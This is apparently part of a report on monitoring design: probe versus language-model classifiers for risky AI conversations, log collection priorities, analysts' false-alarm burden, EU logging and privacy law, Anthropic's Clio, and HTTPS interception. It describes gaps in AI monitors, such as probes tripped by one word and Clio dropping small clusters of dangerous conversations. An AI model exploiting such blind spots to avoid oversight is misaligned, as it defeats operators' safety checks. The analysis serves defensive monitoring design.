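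The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models, with an average AUROC above 0.91, and used roughly a millionth of the computation. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model 55%. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes. If only one in a thousand were, about 4% of the probe's alarms and 5% of the language model's would be correct, so neither should send its alarms straight to a person.

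The saving is much smaller when the probe is only a first filter for a language model, like the quick stage of Anthropic's classifier. In one of the experiments, sending the language model 40% of conversations worked as well as having it read all of them. This cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, and even a free probe couldn't have cut it further unless it passed on fewer conversations.

McKenzie and colleagues had a language model read the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. That makes sense when half the cases are high-stakes, because the median then falls roughly between the two groups. In ordinary traffic with one dangerous case in a thousand, the median case is a typical harmless one. Passing on the conversations with the highest scores would probably be better, and the language model might then need to read only a few percent of them all.

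The millionfold figure also excludes the cost of computing the activations, on the assumption that the policy has already computed them. An operator who rents a model from another company usually can't see its activations, and would have to run the text through a second model to obtain any. Probes can also be crude. One classified a question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

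### Which logs to collect first

Companies that monitor their networks often use a *SIEM* (security information and event management) platform, which gathers logs from many machines, applies rules to them and raises alerts. Most vendors charge by the amount of data the platform takes in, according to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and others.

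The guide suggests that an organization with fewer than 50 staff plan for at least 50 gigabytes of data, and one with more than 5,000 staff for at least a terabyte, but it doesn't say what period these amounts cover. These minimums work out to more than a gigabyte per employee in the small organization and less than 0.2 gigabytes in the large one, so wide logging is probably a heavier burden for small organizations.

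An organization that runs its own platform will probably also need several full-time staff. Heavy logging can slow down devices and add to network traffic, even if nobody reads the logs. The agencies acknowledge that anomaly detection needs a lot of data, but they think security teams more often collect too much than too little, and that the excess makes it harder to write good alarm rules.

Their companion guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, suggests adding logs to the platform in order, starting with security software on individual computers, then network equipment, the servers that control logins, and Windows computers. Cloud services, databases and phones come later. The agencies discourage "logging for the sake of logging". For each source, an organization should consider what the logs are for, how much data they will produce and what analysts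 could learn from them.

This advice is selective but still calls for a lot of data. For connections arriving at a firewall, the guide recommends logging those the firewall blocked and says logging those it allowed is optional. But the highest-priority category alone includes recently run commands, downloaded files and web addresses that users typed. The agencies ordered the categories by what, in their judgment, suits a typical office network, and they tell organizations to adapt the order. Their list has no category for billing records, which exposed the intruder at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory.

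In 2021 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered federal agencies to keep large amounts of log data. A government audit in December 2023 found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline. Agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical problems with logging, and gaps in the threat information they received, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

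OMB withdrew the order in May 2026. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) explains that keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The replacement's requirements are still extensive. Agencies must be able to search their logs immediately for six months and retrieve them for a year. The logs must show who performed an operation, which data someone opened or changed, and who gained new powers on a system.

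One of the costlier parts of the old rules was capturing the full contents of network packets and keeping them for 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) reported that these captures weren't always worth the expense, because agencies were unlikely to discover a breach within three days. In the Storm-0558 intrusion, the Commerce Department learned of the breach 17 days after the hackers first reached its data, so a three-day record would have done little to help reconstruct how it began. A much smaller record kept for months would have been more useful.

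CISA's latest advice, from August 2026, is to decide separately how quickly each kind of log must be available. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes three kinds of storage: expensive storage that analysts can search immediately, cheaper storage for logs they can retrieve later, and unalterable storage for evidence. CISA warns that sending everything to one analysis platform becomes costly and brittle as the volume grows. It also warns against keeping only the platform's processed version, since processing may discard details that an investigator later needs.

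### What analysts say about their alarms

Analysts' time is harder to buy than storage. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems for intrusions, and interviewed 21 people in seven centers. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. One person in the survey reported that one in 100 alerts was a real threat, and another that 50 in 200 were legitimate.

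Many of these alarms were technically correct. The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened, from *benign triggers*, where the activity matched the rule but had an innocent explanation. For instance, one company sold a product called a "drop table", a name that is also the database command for deleting a table, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, presumably because it might also catch a real attack.

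A monitor with access to the company's product list could have dismissed those alarms. The interviewees often wanted more such information, and one said that analysts work better when customers share more about their networks. An extra signal therefore takes up attention mainly when it can raise an alarm by itself, and it may save attention when it helps explain an alarm from another source.

Alahmadi and colleagues recruited people through professional contacts, mostly in Britain and the security industry, so their results may not be typical. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. The difference may partly depend on whether people count benign triggers as false positives.

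Newer surveys suggest the problem is widespread. Stamus Networks' *What the 2025 SANS Detection Response Survey Reveals* reports that 73% of organizations surveyed by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, named false positives as their main challenge in detecting threats. The share that met them "very frequently" rose from 13% to 20% in a year. Stamus sponsored the survey and sells detection products, so it has an interest in the result.

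Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that large companies receive upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, and cites SANS data showing that two thirds of security teams can't keep up. If each alert took ten minutes to check, 3,000 would take 500 hours, a full day's work for more than 60 people. Many organizations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

Yet security teams complain that they can't see enough. Practitioners in SANS's 2026 survey describe too many unconnected alerts and too little shared context, according to Security MEA's *24% of Cyber Leaders Cite Visibility Gaps as Top SOC Challenge*. The headline's 24% comes from a parallel survey of 69 senior executives, so it represents about 17 people. The SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 SOC Survey* (2026) argues that leaders who don't know what their teams can't see will overestimate their protection and spend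 money in the wrong places.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily solve that problem. In the SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, 42% of security operations centers put all their incoming data into a SIEM, often without a plan for managing or retrieving it. In the same survey, 85% of respondents said alerts from security software on individual computers were their main reason to respond. For most teams, the other data is probably more useful for investigating an alarm than for raising one.

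All these surveys measure what people believe about their alarms, and those who answer may be more frustrated than average. Yang (2024) instead used records from a US supercomputing center, where one monitoring tool produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. The center recorded only 227 true attacks from 2002 to 2022. Even if all of them had happened in the last five years of that period, there would have been about 500,000 alerts for each attack. One attack can set off many alerts, however, so the share of correct alerts could be higher than one in 500,000.

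Asking analysts which signals they need may not settle which ones to keep. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations center real alarms from their own workplace. The abstract of *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* reports that the employees correctly separated true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases but could hardly ever justify the decision correctly. The study was small and covered only one center, but if the result holds elsewhere, designers would learn more by removing a signal and checking whether analysts' decisions get worse.

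### The duty to log and the duty to limit data

European law both supports and limits wide monitoring. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose it is used for. Under this principle, called *data minimization*, an operator has to say what a monitor is for and collect no more personal data than that purpose needs.

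The principle doesn't prohibit security monitoring. The GDPR recognizes network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. But the main argument for all-signals monitoring is that nobody knows in advance which signal will reveal the next failure, and that is a poor explanation of why a particular employee's data is necessary. The argument is easier to make for signals that contain no personal data, such as a processor's temperature.

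The EU AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring.

- **Article 12** requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working.
- **Article 26** requires organizations that use the system to monitor it and to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period. The minimum is six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

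These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 extended the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, the date is August 2, 2028. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the high-risk list, so its operator may never have to follow Articles 12 and 26. The GDPR already applies, however, if the agent's logs contain personal data.

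For high-risk systems, the two laws conflict more over what to log and how long to keep it than over whether to log at all. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, and one applicant later complains that the system favors men. Copying every résumé into the log would make the complaint easier to investigate, but it would also create a second collection of private data. The employer could instead log the time, the software version, the score and a reference number, and keep the résumés elsewhere with their own deletion date. But once the employer deleted a résumé, an investigator could see the applicant's score in the log but not the text the system had scored.

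The AI Act allows such compromises, since it requires logging of relevant events rather than every available signal, and data protection law can override its rule on how long to keep the logs. The Act's six-month minimum is also shorter than the year for which US agencies must be able to retrieve their security logs. In the US, OMB also told CISA to advise agencies on how to prevent logs from capturing or exposing data unlawfully.

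Signals chosen for their security value can still be private. The Australian and American agencies' list of priority logs for email systems includes senders, recipients, subject lines and attachment names. A subject line can reveal an employee's illness even if nobody opens the message.

Storing such data is a risk even if no analyst looks at it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *How to know if it is safe to log sensitive information* advises its programmers to assume that someone else could read anything they write to a log. An operator can reduce this risk by leaving private content out of its records, as Claude Code does by default.

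### Letting machines read more than people do

Another way to protect privacy is to let software read everything and show people only part of it, as OpenAI does with its internal monitor. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that goes further by showing people general patterns across millions of conversations, so they don't have to read the conversations themselves.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of Clio's privacy, describes how the system works:

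1. A language model describes each conversation briefly, for example by stating what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Clio groups similar conversations and produces a summary of each group.
3. It removes groups with too few conversations or users. The limit might be 50 conversations.
4. Another language model checks each summary for private details and rates it from 1 (such as one containing names) to 5 (only general information).

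The minimum group size protects individuals well but seriously limits Clio's use as a monitor. If 100 dangerous conversations in a million were all alike, they could form a group large enough to appear. If they were split evenly among ten different kinds, each group would have only ten conversations, and Clio would remove them all under a limit of 50. The dangerous conversations might also disappear into larger groups of harmless ones. A system like Clio can therefore help an operator notice a new pattern of misuse, but it can't replace a monitor that flags individual cases.

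As with OpenAI's monitor, the company still holds the original conversations. Clio's protections also depend partly on language models following instructions and detecting each other's mistakes. *CLIOPATRA* examines how an outsider could still extract private information from the summaries. An operator that shows people only summaries still has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps the original conversations.

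### Decrypting traffic to inspect it

Sometimes collecting a signal makes a system less safe. Encryption normally prevents anyone between a browser and a website from reading what they exchange. Some antivirus programs and company gateways decrypt this traffic to inspect it, then send it on over a second encrypted connection. The browser can check only its own connection to the inspection product, so the user depends on that product to secure the connection to the website.

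*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) describes a way for websites to detect intercepted encrypted connections. A browser tells a website which browser it is, and each browser has a characteristic way of setting up an encrypted connection. If the name and the setup don't match, something has probably intercepted the connection. *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception* (2017), by Bursztein, one of the researchers, reports that 4% to 10% of encrypted web traffic was intercepted, and that the inspection products usually weakened its encryption.

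TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* recounts an earlier warning. In 2015, the journalist Hanno Böck examined three popular antivirus packages and found that all of them made users' connections less secure. Some exposed users to known attacks, and others accepted weaker forms of encryption.

These measurements are too old to show how common or harmful interception is today. A newer version of the encryption standard, published in 2018, removed many weak options, but an inspection product can still make mistakes when it sets up the second connection. The practice continues, since the agencies' 2025 list of priority logs includes records from products that inspect encrypted web traffic.

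A company that decrypts all its employees' traffic risks weakening the encryption, even if nobody reads the traffic. If it needs the contents, it may be able to collect them on the machine at one end of the connection, where software already handles them in readable form. AgentSight reads a coding agent's messages to its language model this way, without putting a second connection in the middle. The collected messages still need protection, but the encryption between the agent and the model is not weakened.
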